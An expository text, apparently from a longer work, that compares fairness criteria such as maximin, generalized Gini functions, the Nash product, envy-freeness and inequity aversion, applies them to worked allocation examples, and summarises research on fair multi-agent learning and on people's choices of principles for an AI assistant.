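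Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals rather than decision theory. Rawls left out probabilities to model autonomy and reciprocity between people, while Harsanyi assumed equal chances to model impersonality. If Moehler is right, the veil of ignorance cannot settle which ideal to adopt, because each philosopher built his own into it. The case for maximin then has to rest on the claims of the worst-off themselves, with little support from self-interested caution behind the veil.

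### What people choose for an AI assistant

Rawls and Harsanyi also predicted what people would choose. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested these predictions in five online studies with 2,508 participants, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension checks.

Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees in separate fields, some dense and some sparse, with help from an AI assistant. In most of the studies, participants believed the other three were people, although they were bots. The participant chose whether the assistant would follow the principle of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields, or of collecting trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Participants expected a bonus for every tree in their own harvest. Some participants,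 picked at random, learned which field was theirs before they chose the principle, and the others learned it afterwards.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as without it. This estimate was rough because the analysis included only 209 people (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). The odds were 2.6 times as high in a second study and 2.2 times as high in a third, which participants played as a real-time game. Each of these two studies had more than 700 people. Most people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged.

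Weidinger and colleagues then gave everyone a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some participants now stood to gain by switching. Of those who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66 percent of the veiled group kept their choice, compared with 30 percent of the group that had known its fields. Of those who had first chosen the largest harvest, only 29 percent of the veiled group and 33 percent of the other group kept theirs.

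These results count against Harsanyi's prediction. A participant who thought each field equally likely could expect a larger bonus from the principle that collected the most trees, but most chose the other one. The results do not fit Rawls's account either, because his choosers care only about themselves. Whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about half of the variation in what they had chosen (51.2 percent in the first study), while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. They gave these explanations after choosing and seeing the result, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. In the fourth study, the veil still made a difference even though participants knew that the others were bots and could not be treated unfairly.

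The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only bar charts of the results. The veil then had no detectable effect on participants' choice of principle, although the study was about as large as the first. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need a verbal description to reason about principles. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may also have suggested the answer. Either way, participants' ranking of the same distributions depended on the wording, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing a settled preference to them.

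Participants also had only two principles to choose from. In earlier experiments that Weidinger and colleagues cite, Frohlich and Oppenheimer found support for a mixed rule, which guarantees everyone a minimum income and then maximizes the average.

### Maximin, leximin and the generalized Gini function

Maximin, or W = min(u_1, …, u_n), ignores every share except the lowest. Allocations 2 and 4 both have a lowest share of 3, so maximin ranks them equal and fails the Pareto condition.

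Leximin breaks ties in the lowest share by comparing the second-lowest shares, then the third-lowest if those are also equal, and so on. Allocations 2 and 4 tie on the lowest share, but their second-lowest shares are 6 and 3, so allocation 2 ranks higher. Rawls favoured this version where ties need breaking. Allocation 3 still ranks first of the four because its lowest share, 4, is the largest.

A generalized Gini function looks at every share but gives the lower ones more weight. Sort the shares from lowest to highest, so that u_(1) is the lowest, and compute

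G = w_1·u_(1) + w_2·u_(2) + … + w_n·u_(n),

where the weights are positive, add up to 1 and get strictly smaller from w_1 to w_n. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a function meets the three conditions on a welfare function. Positive weights make G rise with every Pareto improvement. Sorting makes it indifferent to who has which share, and the falling weights make it rise when a better-off agent gives something to a worse-off one.

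With weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), allocation 1 scores 0.5·1 + 0.3·6 + 0.2·12 = 4.7. The table gives the scores for three sets of weights, each starting with the weight on the lowest share.

| Weights | Allocation 1 | Allocation 2 | Allocation 3 | Allocation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | **5.5** | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 4.7 | **4.9** | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 | **4.3** | 3.0 |

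The weights determine how much a gain to one agent counts against a loss to another. Moving from allocation 1 to allocation 2 takes 4 units from A and gives C 2, so it raises G only if the weight on the lowest share is more than twice the weight on the highest. The ratio is 1.6 in the first row and 2.5 in the second. Equal weights would turn G into the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest share would turn it into maximin. The weights can also be read as a degree of caution behind the veil of ignorance. A chooser who has an equal chance of every position and counts worse outcomes more heavily ranks allocations by G.

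The generalized Gini function G favours the worse off, but it does not express Parfit's priority view, because its weights depend on an agent's rank. In allocation 2, with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), B has 6 and an extra unit for B adds 0.3 to G. If C's share rose from 3 to 7, B would become the worst off and the extra unit would add 0.5, even though B still has 6. On Parfit's view, the value of the extra unit would not change, because it depends only on how much B has. In this respect G is closer to valuing equality, since it depends on how agents compare with one another.

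### Large losses for tiny gains

Harsanyi's main moral objection to the difference principle is that any gain to the worst-off position, however small, outweighs any loss to the others. Suppose a fifth allocation gives each agent 3.1 units. Compared with allocation 2, C gains 0.1 and the other two together lose 7.8, yet maximin and leximin both rank the fifth allocation higher. In one of Harsanyi's examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The second is dying of cancer and would live a few months longer with it. The difference principle requires treating the second patient, who is worse off.

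Rawls's restriction to the basic structure excludes the doctor's decision but not another of Harsanyi's cases, which concerns institutions. In that case, a society can pay for a very expensive treatment that slightly improves one severely disabled person's condition, but only by closing higher education to many others. Rawls accepted such implications because he held that sacrificing the worst-off person's interests for a greater total benefit would treat that person merely as a means. Harsanyi answered that declining to spend resources on someone who has no prior right to them does not use that person at all, and that if it did, denying the students their education for a tiny benefit would use them even more.

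Rawls also warned against relying on counterexamples, since every moral theory is probably wrong somewhere. Harsanyi agreed that the two theories would recommend much the same thing in most ordinary situations. But maximin differs from its rivals in cases where a tiny gain for the worst-off means a large loss for everyone else, so a bad answer in those cases is a serious fault.

The objection does not defeat weaker forms of priority. On Parfit's view, a large enough benefit to the better off outweighs a small one to the worst-off. With weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), G prefers allocation 2 to 3.1 units each, scoring them 4.1 and 3.1. It lets the best-off agent lose up to 7 units for each unit that the worst-off agent gains, provided that their ranks do not change. This ratio needs to be justified, and neither Parfit's argument nor the three conditions on a welfare function determine it. Maximin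 takes the most extreme position on the ratio, since it accepts any loss to the best-off agent for any gain to the worst-off, on the same condition.

### RAWL·E agents

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) introduces RAWL·E, learning agents built around maximin. Four agents move around a grid, where they can gather berries, eat them, or throw them to one another. An agent dies when its health runs out. Its well-being is roughly the number of days it has left to live, calculated from its health and the berries in its bag.

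At every step, a RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being among all four agents before and after its action. It adds 0.4 to its own reward if this minimum has risen, subtracts 0.4 if it has fallen, and adds nothing if it is unchanged. The agent then learns from the resulting reward. This is the rule in the paper's formula, but the paper's description of the experiments is stricter and subtracts 0.4 whenever the agent could have raised the minimum and did something else.

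The comparison agents learn in the same way but without the extra term. They get a reward of 1.0 for gathering a berry and 1.0 for eating one. RAWL·E agents get 0.8 for each, so that they do not simply collect more reward. Both groups get 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent.

Woodgate and colleagues tried two kinds of unequal opportunity. In the allotment harvest, each agent can gather only on its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. In the capabilities harvest, tall agents can see only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In both, agents can reduce the inequality by throwing berries to each other. Each test ran for 2,000 episodes of at most 50 steps. The table combines the results with those in the full version of the paper (2024). The Gini index in the first row measures inequality, from 0 when all agents have the same amount to 1 when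 one agent has everything.

| Average over episodes | Allotment, comparison | Allotment, RAWL·E | Capabilities, comparison | Capabilities, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Fewest berries eaten by one agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |

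In the allotments, inequality of well-being halved and the worst-off agent's well-being rose by half. The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant. Well-being counts the berries an agent carries as well as its health, so the worst-off agents probably gained mostly by holding more food, and they did not clearly eat more. Episodes also lasted slightly longer, 48.19 steps against 47.36 in the allotments, a difference Woodgate and colleagues call negligible.

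The total rose along with the minimum, so these scenarios never involved the hard choice between allocations 2 and 3, where the others lose more than C gains. The reward design would also have softened that choice. A RAWL·E agent gets 0.4 for raising the minimum by any amount and 0.8 for eating a berry itself, so its own meal can outweigh a benefit to the worst-off. It has a personal preference with some priority for the worst-off added. The comparison also doesn't completely isolate the effect of the extra term. The reward for throwing a berry is half the reward for eating one for the comparison agents, but five-eighths for RAWL·E agents, which makes throwing more attractive to them even without the extra term. A third group, with the RAWL·E agents' lower rewards but without the extra term, would have shown how much this matters.

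Rawls might not have recognized the agents as applying his principle, since he meant it for institutions and they use it to choose single actions. Woodgate (2025) reports better results in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* from later agents, called PriENE, that combine several moral principles.

### Learning policies for many sets of weights

A designer who prefers a generalized Gini function to maximin has to choose its weights, and may not know in advance which weights users will want. Siddique, Li and Cao train a single network that takes the weights as an input, so users can set them after training. They study one learner that receives a list of rewards, one for each user or goal it serves, rather than several learners with their own rewards.

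Their simplest method estimates each user's future return for every action and picks the action with the highest G. This can lead to a bad choice because it ignores rewards already earned. Suppose the learner has earned 10 for the first user and nothing for the second. It can now add (0, 10) or (5, 5), and G gives a weight of 0.8 to the worse-off user and 0.2 to the other. Based on future returns alone, the options score 2 and 5, so the method picks the second. But with the earlier rewards included, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so the first option is better. The second method therefore includes the rewards so far in what the learner observes.

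The third method also lets the learner choose at random between actions, with probabilities that it learns. Suppose three policies yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for two users. With the same weights, they score 2, 2 and 4. Tossing a coin between the first two gives each user an expected 5. Because G is applied to expected returns, this scores 5, higher than any of the three policies alone, even though one user still gets nothing each time. Randomizing also matters for a theorem in the paper, which states that a policy with the highest G always maximizes some ordinary weighted sum of the returns. Without the coin toss, the theorem is false in this example, because (4, 4) has the highest G but no weighted sum ranks it first.

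Siddique and colleagues tested the three methods on managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, on gathering gold, gems and stones in a small grid, and on choosing advertisements for seven products. In all three tasks, their methods got higher G scores than three existing methods that also learn many policies at once. This is expected, since the existing methods do not optimize for G. In the conservation task, the new methods also kept the two species closer to balance under weights not used in training. The gathering task gave a more informative result, that fairness did not have to reduce the total. There, the randomizing method collected the most resources of the three new methods and had the highest G score, even though its returns were spread less evenly. The new methods so far handle only tasks with a limited list of possible actions.

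## The Nash product and shares that nobody envies

Maximizing the total and raising the lowest share both require comparing A's units with C's. Another approach relies only on each party's own valuation. It treats a division as fair if each party can accept it, either because it gains enough over having no agreement or because it would not exchange its share for anyone else's. Economists developed these two ideas separately, and both lead to the Nash product.

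### Nash's bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) studies two people who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on how. In its example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each assigns a value to every item, and if they fail to agree, neither gains anything. Under Nash's solution, Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, they would gain 14 and 4, which would raise the total from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56.

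Nash derived the product from four conditions that apply to the set of all pairs of gains the two people could reach, including by lottery.

- Efficiency: no available bargain is better for both people than the chosen one.
- Symmetry: if the set looks the same when the two people swap places, they gain equally.
- Scale: multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive number does not change the bargain, because a utility scale has no natural unit.
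- Independence: if some bargains become unavailable but the chosen one does not, the choice stays the same.

The proof is short.

1. Take the pair of gains with the highest product and rescale both people's utilities so that this pair becomes (1, 1).
2. No available pair now adds up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave a small chance of that pair and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1.
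3. The available pairs therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which no pair adds up to more than 2. In that larger set, symmetry and efficiency leave only (1, 1).
4. The original set contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is its solution too.

Independence is the easiest condition to dispute. Suppose two people can split 10 units and agree on 5 each. If a new rule then limits the second person to at most 5, independence requires that they still settle on 5 each, although the most the second person could get has halved. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of axioms singles out a solution that gives both people the same fraction of the most they could each get, which here means 6.67 and 3.33.

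The efficiency condition matters less, because Roth (1977) showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that one can replace it with the requirement that both people do better than they would without an agreement. In a second paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) also derived his solution from a model of the negotiation itself, in which each person acts independently.

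### Rescaling and proportional fairness

The product extends to three agents. If A, B and C all get nothing without an agreement, allocation 2 has the highest product, 144. Now suppose C counts its share in thirds of a unit, so that all of C's numbers triple. Allocation 2 now has the highest total, by 23 to 21, where allocation 1 had it before. Maximin switches from allocation 3 to allocation 2, where the lowest number is now 6. But every product triples, so their order stays the same. Applying the rule therefore doesn't require knowing how A's units compare with C's.

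Engineers who share out capacity in communication networks call the same rule proportional fairness. An allocation x* is proportionally fair if, for every other feasible allocation x,

(x_1 − x*_1)/x*_1 + … + (x_n − x*_n)/x*_n ≤ 0.

An allocation is proportionally fair if the percentage gains from switching to any other allocation never add up to more than the percentage losses. Switching from allocation 2 to allocation 1 gives A 50 percent more and C 67 percent less. Switching from allocation 2 to allocation 3 gives C 33 percent more, but A 37.5 percent less and B 17 percent less. Allocation 2 is therefore proportionally fair. If the agents can also use lotteries, the allocation that meets this condition is always the one with the highest product. Without lotteries, the allocation with the highest product may fail the condition.

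Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that a network can settle at a proportionally fair allocation when senders follow simple rules for adjusting their own rates.

### One formula from the total to maximin

Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, placed proportional fairness in a family of rules. Each rule maximizes the sum of U(x_i) over all agents, where

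U(x) = x^(1−α)/(1−α), or log x if α = 1.

With α = 0 the sum is the plain total, and with α = 1 it is the logarithm of the Nash product. With α = 2 the rule minimizes the total time users need to send one unit of data each, which Virtamo calls potential delay in *Fairness*. As α grows, the solution approaches maximin.

Mo and Walrand's example is a network of two links. User 1 sends data over both links, user 2 only over the first and user 3 only over the second. If each link can carry 12 units, every unit given to user 1 leaves one unit less for each of the others. The table shows the users' rates under several values of α and which of the four allocations the rule selects.

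| α | Rule | Rates of users 1, 2, 3 | Choice among allocations 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Greatest total | 0, 12, 12 | 1 |
| 1 | Nash product | 4, 8, 8 | 2 |
| 2 | Least potential delay | 5.0, 7.0, 7.0 | 2 |
| 3 | Stronger priority | 5.3, 6.7, 6.7 | 3 |
| ∞ | Maximin | 6, 6, 6 | 3 |

Mo and Walrand write that people disagree about which rates are fair. One can argue for equal rates, but user 1 then uses more capacity than the others.

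The square root and −1/u², which illustrated Parfit's priority view, are the members of this family with α = 0.5 and α = 3. Allocation 2 ranks first for any α between about 0.4 and 2.5, so the case for it does not depend on using exactly the product. But only the product (α = 1) always ranks allocations the same way after one agent's numbers are rescaled. Tripling C's numbers adds log 3 to every allocation's score when α = 1, but changes how much C counts for any other α.

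### Goods that nobody can split

Suppose A and B have to divide a bicycle, a guitar and a lamp. Each distributes 100 points among the three items.

| | Bicycle | Guitar | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| B | 70 | 20 | 10 |

The product is highest when B gets the bicycle and A gets the rest. A then values its share at 40 points and B values its share at 70, so the product is 2,800. The next-highest product is 2,000, when B also gets the lamp. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, use four criteria to judge such divisions.

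- A division is envy-free if no agent values another's share above its own. This one is not, because A values its own share at 40 and B's at 60.
- It is proportional if each of the n agents gets at least 1/n of the value that it places on all the goods together. A would need 50 points, so the division fails this test too.
- An agent's maximin share is the most it could guarantee itself if it sorted the goods into n bundles and the others picked first. A's best plan is to put the bicycle in one bundle and the other two items in the second, which guarantees it 40 points. Both agents get at least their maximin share.
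- A division is envy-free up to one good if taking a single item out of the envied share is enough to end the envy. This division passes, because B has nothing left without the bicycle.

No division of these items is envy-free, because whoever doesn't get the bicycle envies the other. The last criterion minimally relaxes envy-freeness for such cases.

### Why the highest product limits envy

An older argument connects the product with envy when the goods can be split. Every agent gets the same budget of play money, and prices are set so that when each agent buys the bundle it likes best, together they buy exactly what is available. Nobody envies anyone, because each agent could have afforded any other agent's bundle. When each agent's value for a good is proportional to the amount it gets, the resulting divisions are exactly those with the highest product.

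Such prices may not exist for indivisible goods, but Caragiannis and colleagues proved that every division with the highest product is envy-free up to one good and Pareto-efficient, meaning that no Pareto improvement is possible. The theorem assumes that an agent's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items. Agents can limit envy simply by taking turns picking their favourite items, but this may leave trades that would benefit both sides, such as one item for several. Maximizing the total or the lowest value can leave an agent envying another's bundle even after any one item is removed from it.

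Efficiency follows at once, because a Pareto improvement would raise the product. For envy, suppose that A still envies B whichever single item one takes out of B's bundle. Move one item from B to A, choosing the one that costs B least relative to what A gains. Let A value its own bundle at a, the moved item at b and B's whole bundle at c. The product then changes by a factor of at least

(1 + b/a)·(1 − b/c),

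which is greater than 1 exactly when a + b < c. That inequality is just A's remaining envy, so the move raises the product, and the original division cannot have had the highest one.

A user of Spliddit, a free website for fair division, found such a case. Three people each valued five goods at 200 points apiece, and the site gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others. Its algorithm guaranteed everyone their maximin share of 200 points and then maximized the total, but every division of these goods gives the same total. Moving one good from the person with three to a person with one doubles the recipient's points and cuts the giver's by a third, so the product of the three people's points rises by a third. Spliddit has used the product since May 2016.

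Maximizing the Nash product among n agents guarantees each of them only a fraction 2/(1 + √(4n − 3)) of their maximin share, which is one half for three agents. But when Caragiannis and colleagues checked 1,281 real divisions on Spliddit, maximizing the product gave everyone their full maximin share in more than 95 percent of them and never gave anyone less than three-quarters of it.

In *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) proved that, among continuous welfare functions that rise with every agent's utility, only those equivalent to the product guarantee that removing k goods from an envied share ends the envy, for any fixed number k. The result applies to problems in which everyone can get something. For example, suppose A values each of 40 identical goods at 1 point and B values each at 3. Maximizing the total gives everything to B. Maximin gives A 30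 goods and B 10, worth 30 points to each, and B envies A until 20 of A's goods are removed. With 400 goods, 200 would have to be removed. The product gives each agent half in both cases.

These guarantees can fail when some goods are worth more together than apart, as a left shoe and a right shoe are. In some such cases, no division is both efficient and envy-free up to one good. A stronger criterion requires envy to end whichever item one removes from the envied share. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives a case with three agents and eight goods in which no division meets this criterion, using valuations where items lose value as a bundle grows. For values that add up, *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) describes the question of whether such a division always exists as open beyond three agents, apart from special cases.

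The agents may also lie about their valuations. If A reports 75, 15 and 10 points for the bicycle, guitar and lamp, maximizing the product gives A the bicycle, which it really values at 60, instead of the other two items, which it values at 40 together. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues explain in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* that truthfulness, fairness and efficiency conflict when an agent's value for a set of items is the sum of its values for each item. Maximizing the product achieves all three if each agent values every item at either 0 or 1 and the rule breaks ties in a fixed order.

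The theorem applies only to divisions that exactly maximize the Nash product. This may be its most serious limit for learning agents, which seldom find an exact maximum. A division whose product is close to the highest can violate every guarantee. *Improving Nash Social Welfare Approximations* notes that existing approximation algorithms aim only for a high product and miss some of the fairness properties that justify maximizing it.

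### Logarithms in social dilemmas

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu and colleagues replace the sum of payoffs in an agent's objective with a sum of logarithms. In a game with two players, each maximizes the logarithm of its own payoff plus λ times the logarithm of the other's. Let R be the payoff to each for mutual cooperation, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. A player whose partner cooperates scores (1 + λ)·log R by cooperating and log T + λ·log S by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good if

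λ ≥ (log T − log R)/(log R − log S).

With T = 5, R = 3 and S = 1, the threshold is about 0.46. If the players add payoffs instead, the threshold becomes (T − R)/(R − S), which is 1. The defector's gain of 2 then offsets the partner's loss of 2, so even a player who counts both equally is indifferent. With logarithms, the loss counts for more because the partner's payoff falls to a third while the defector's rises by only two-thirds.

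A weight above the threshold makes mutual cooperation stable, but it does not ensure that the players reach it. If mutual defection gives each player 2, it also remains stable until λ reaches about 0.76, so two players with λ = 0.5 could keep defecting.

For learning agents, expected returns take the place of payoffs. Agent i maximizes

J_i = log V_i + λ·(sum of log V_j over the other agents),

where V_j is agent j's expected return from the start of the episode. The slope of log V is 1/V, so during training the algorithm divides each agent's expected gain or loss from an action by that agent's expected return. If A can expect 12 units and C can expect 1, a unit for C counts twelve times as much as a unit for A, before λ is applied. Because the logarithm applies to expected returns, an agent that has a good chance of a high return counts as well off even if it ends up with nothing.

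Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. With λ = 1, agents trained on logarithms eventually collected about 120 apples per episode, in similar shares. Agents trained on the plain sum collected about 40. Only two of them learned to harvest, and the Gini index was near 0.8.

The plain sum is the number of apples collected, so agents that collected a third as many failed at their own objective. Their failure doesn't show that aiming for the total leads to a low total, and the lazy agent problem is a likely explanation for it. Xu and colleagues suggest that dividing by expected returns weakens the distracting signal from other agents' rewards. When they varied λ, the more stable of their two algorithms produced the highest total at λ = 0.7, and the lowest total and least equal shares at λ = 1. This fits Willis and colleagues' finding that agents do better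 when they keep some self-interest.

The evidence comes from a single game, in which apples regrew fast enough that seven agents hardly had to compete for them. Xu and colleagues have no proof that learning converges, and they suggest repeating the comparison with stronger algorithms for maximizing the plain sum. A harder test would make apples scarce, so that a larger share for one agent meant a smaller share for another.

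In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, Wang and Xu (2026) studied how fast agents can learn to maximize the Nash product. Their agents repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards and exchange estimates with their neighbours. Over T rounds, the agents' accumulated shortfall from the best possible product grows no faster than T^(3/4). When the agents only have to avoid options that are worse than another in every respect, the shortfall grows no faster than √T. Wang and Xu attribute the difference to the fairness requirement. But the two figures are upper limits on different shortfalls, so some of the difference may come from the method of proof.

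### Zero payoffs, outside options and need

The Nash product is zero if any agent gets nothing, so it ranks (12, 6, 0) equal to (0, 0, 0), which violates the Pareto condition. Caragiannis and colleagues avoid this by first finding the largest group of agents who can all get something, then maximizing the product within that group. With three agents and two items, one agent must still go without, and the choice of that agent can be arbitrary.

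Payoffs just above zero also cause problems for the Nash product. Raising C from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the product, which would justify cutting A from 12 units to just over 6. In the prisoner's dilemma, as S approaches zero, the threshold for λ falls to zero, so the slightest concern for the partner is enough for cooperation. Xu and colleagues assume that all payoffs are positive, which excludes the standard version where a lone cooperator gets 0. Their threshold also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff raises the threshold from 0.46 to 0.86, while the threshold for the plain sum stays at 1.

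In bargaining, zero stands for what each party gets without an agreement, so the result depends on how well each party would do without one. Suppose A could get 7 units alone, and B and C nothing. The gains are then 5, 6 and 1 under allocation 1, with a product of 30, and 1, 6 and 3 under allocation 2, with a product of 18. A would reject the other two allocations. The rule now selects allocation 1, so A's outside option reduces C's share from 3 units to 1. This is a plausible prediction of what self-interested parties would agree to, but it is hard to defend as a moral ranking, particularly if A owes its outside option to luck or force.

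The Nash product also doesn't account for need, because multiplying one agent's utility by a constant doesn't change which division maximizes the product. Suppose A and C divide 12 units of food, and each unit does C ten times as much good because C is starving. The product is still highest when each gets 6 units, as it would be if their needs were equal.

C can even get less because it is desperate. Suppose x units are worth x to A but √x to C, so that C's first few units matter most. If C gets x units, the product is √x·(12 − x), which is highest when x is 4. A gets the other 8 units, and C envies A. (The argument with play money does not rule this out, because it assumes that value is proportional to the amount.)

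A designer can make the product respond to need by moving C's zero point. If C requires 5 units to survive, the designer can count only what C gets beyond those 5, and maximizing the product then gives C 8.5 units. But choosing that zero point requires comparing C's needs with A's, which the product was supposed to make unnecessary.

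## Equality between agents and aversion to unequal rewards

Utilitarians favour equal shares when a unit does more good to someone who has little, and prioritarians favour them because people with less have a stronger claim. Neither group thinks it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Parfit calls people who do think this "telic" (short for "teleological") egalitarians.

### The case for equality

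The philosopher Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that inequality is bad because it is unfair, provided that the worse off neither chose nor deserved their position. In an example from *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014), someone gives one piece of candy to Andrea and two to Rebecca. Andrea will immediately call this unfair, even though she has more candy than before, because she received less than Rebecca.

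According to Temkin, the priority view cannot explain such complaints, or why some well-off people feel guilty about faring much better than others. A prioritarian can regret that the others fare badly, but the only thing a prioritarian can regret about their own good fortune is that it is not greater.

Hausman (2014) doubts that unfairness explains what is bad about inequality. Suppose two people have a pleasant day's hiking, and the happier one happens to see an eagle. A telic egalitarian must say it would have been better if the other hiker had seen it, even with the same total well-being. If "unfair" here just means "unequal", calling the outcome unfair adds nothing. Temkin's condition about choice and desert adds something to the word's meaning, but the hikers meet that condition, and many people will still see nothing wrong with their day.

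Few egalitarians care only about equality. Parfit compares an outcome with everyone at 150 to two unequal ones. Most egalitarians would prefer the outcome with half the people at 199 and half at 200, where people have far more and the inequality is slight. But they would prefer everyone at 150 to half at 101 and half at 200. Parfit notes that egalitarians have no principled way to decide how much equality counts against well-being.

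A simple formula for such a mixed view subtracts a penalty for every gap between two agents:

W = (x_1 + … + x_n) − k·(sum of the gaps between all pairs),

where x_i is agent i's share and k is the weight on equality. The gaps add up to 22 in allocation 1, 10 in allocation 2, 2 in allocation 3 and 0 in allocation 4. Allocation 1 comes first if k is below about 0.17, allocation 2 if k is between that and 0.375, and allocation 3 if k is between 0.375 and 2.5. Only an egalitarian with an even larger k would choose allocation 4. With three agents and k below 0.5, W ranks allocations exactly as a generalized Gini function does, with weights in the proportions 1 + 2k, 1 and 1 − 2k, so it never ranks a Pareto improvement lower.

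### The levelling-down objection

Suppose the agents have allocation 3, (5, 5, 4), until an accident destroys part of the stock and leaves them with allocation 4, (3, 3, 3). Everyone is worse off, but the inequality is gone. A telic egalitarian must say that the accident made things better in one way. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection. In his harsher example, half of all people are blind, and a telic egalitarian has to say that blinding the rest would be an improvement in one way.

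An egalitarian with a moderate k can answer that allocation 4 is still worse overall, but this does not meet the objection that levelling down is not good in any respect. Parfit (2012) adds that a moral theory whose overall verdicts are acceptable can still deserve rejection if its claims about what makes an outcome better are implausible.

One way to avoid this problem is to give up the telic view. Deontic egalitarians, in Parfit's terms, think that people should sometimes aim for equality, but for reasons such as justice and not because equality makes the outcome better. They can hold that there is a reason to remove inequality only when doing so helps the worse off. But their view may not cover inequalities that nobody caused. Suppose we are about to share out some resources equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. If our only reason for equal shares was to avoid favouritism,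 we have no reason to redistribute, because favouritism did not cause the inequality.

Temkin keeps the telic view and attacks the principle he thinks underlies the objection. This principle, which he calls the Slogan, is that one outcome cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. He gives two counterexamples.

- In one afterlife, saints and sinners fare as they deserve. In another, the saints fare no worse, but the sinners fare better than the saints. The second is worse for nobody, yet most people would find something bad about mass murderers doing better than saints.
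- A generation can use up its resources and have children now, or conserve them and have children a few years later. The later children would be different people with better lives. Using up the resources is worse for nobody, since the children born now would otherwise never have existed, but it still seems the worse policy.

The philosopher John Broome replied that the change in the first example is bad for the saints, because suffering an injustice harms a person. Temkin then removed the saints from the example. If only sinners exist and they all live as well as saints deserve to, he argued, the injustice cannot be bad for them, because they benefit from it. Broome answered that this case involves no injustice, because desert only determines how people should fare relative to one another. The philosopher Marc Ramsay defends the Slogan more broadly, arguing that values such as freedom, rights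 and virtue can be explained by what they do for people, whereas equality of outcome cannot.

Temkin also uses the argument against prioritarians, drawing on the philosopher Ingmar Persson. Because prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, they already accept that the goodness of an outcome depends on more than how much people gain. This is true, but prioritarians never have to call an outcome better in any way when nobody gains. One can reject the Slogan because of the saints and still see nothing good in allocation 4.

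Temkin's argument shows that the levelling-down objection doesn't by itself refute telic egalitarianism, but it gives no independent reason to value equality. He accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than one where only some people are, but denies that we should therefore blind anyone. The choice between allocations depends less on this dispute than on the size of k. Like everyone else, telic egalitarians who give equality moderate weight choose allocation 3 over allocation 4.

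### Envy and guilt in one formula

Economists asked a different question, which is whether people dislike inequality enough to pay to reduce it. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function for such people:

U_i = x_i − [α/(n − 1)]·(sum of x_j − x_i over agents who have more) − [β/(n − 1)]·(sum of x_i − x_j over agents who have less).

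The weight α measures how much an agent dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Researchers often call these envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β and that β is at least 0 but less than 1. With two people and β = 0.5, someone who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other. At β = 1 they would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 who is behind would give up a dollar if doing so cost the other person at least 1.25 dollars.

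Suppose A, B and C all have α = 2 and β = 0.9. In allocation 1, A receives 6 more than B and 11 more than C, so its utility is 12 − 0.45·17 = 4.35.

| Allocation | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.35 | −2.25 | −15 | −12.9 |
| 2 | **4.85** | 2.65 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.55 | **4.55** | 2 | **11.1** |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | **3** | 9 |

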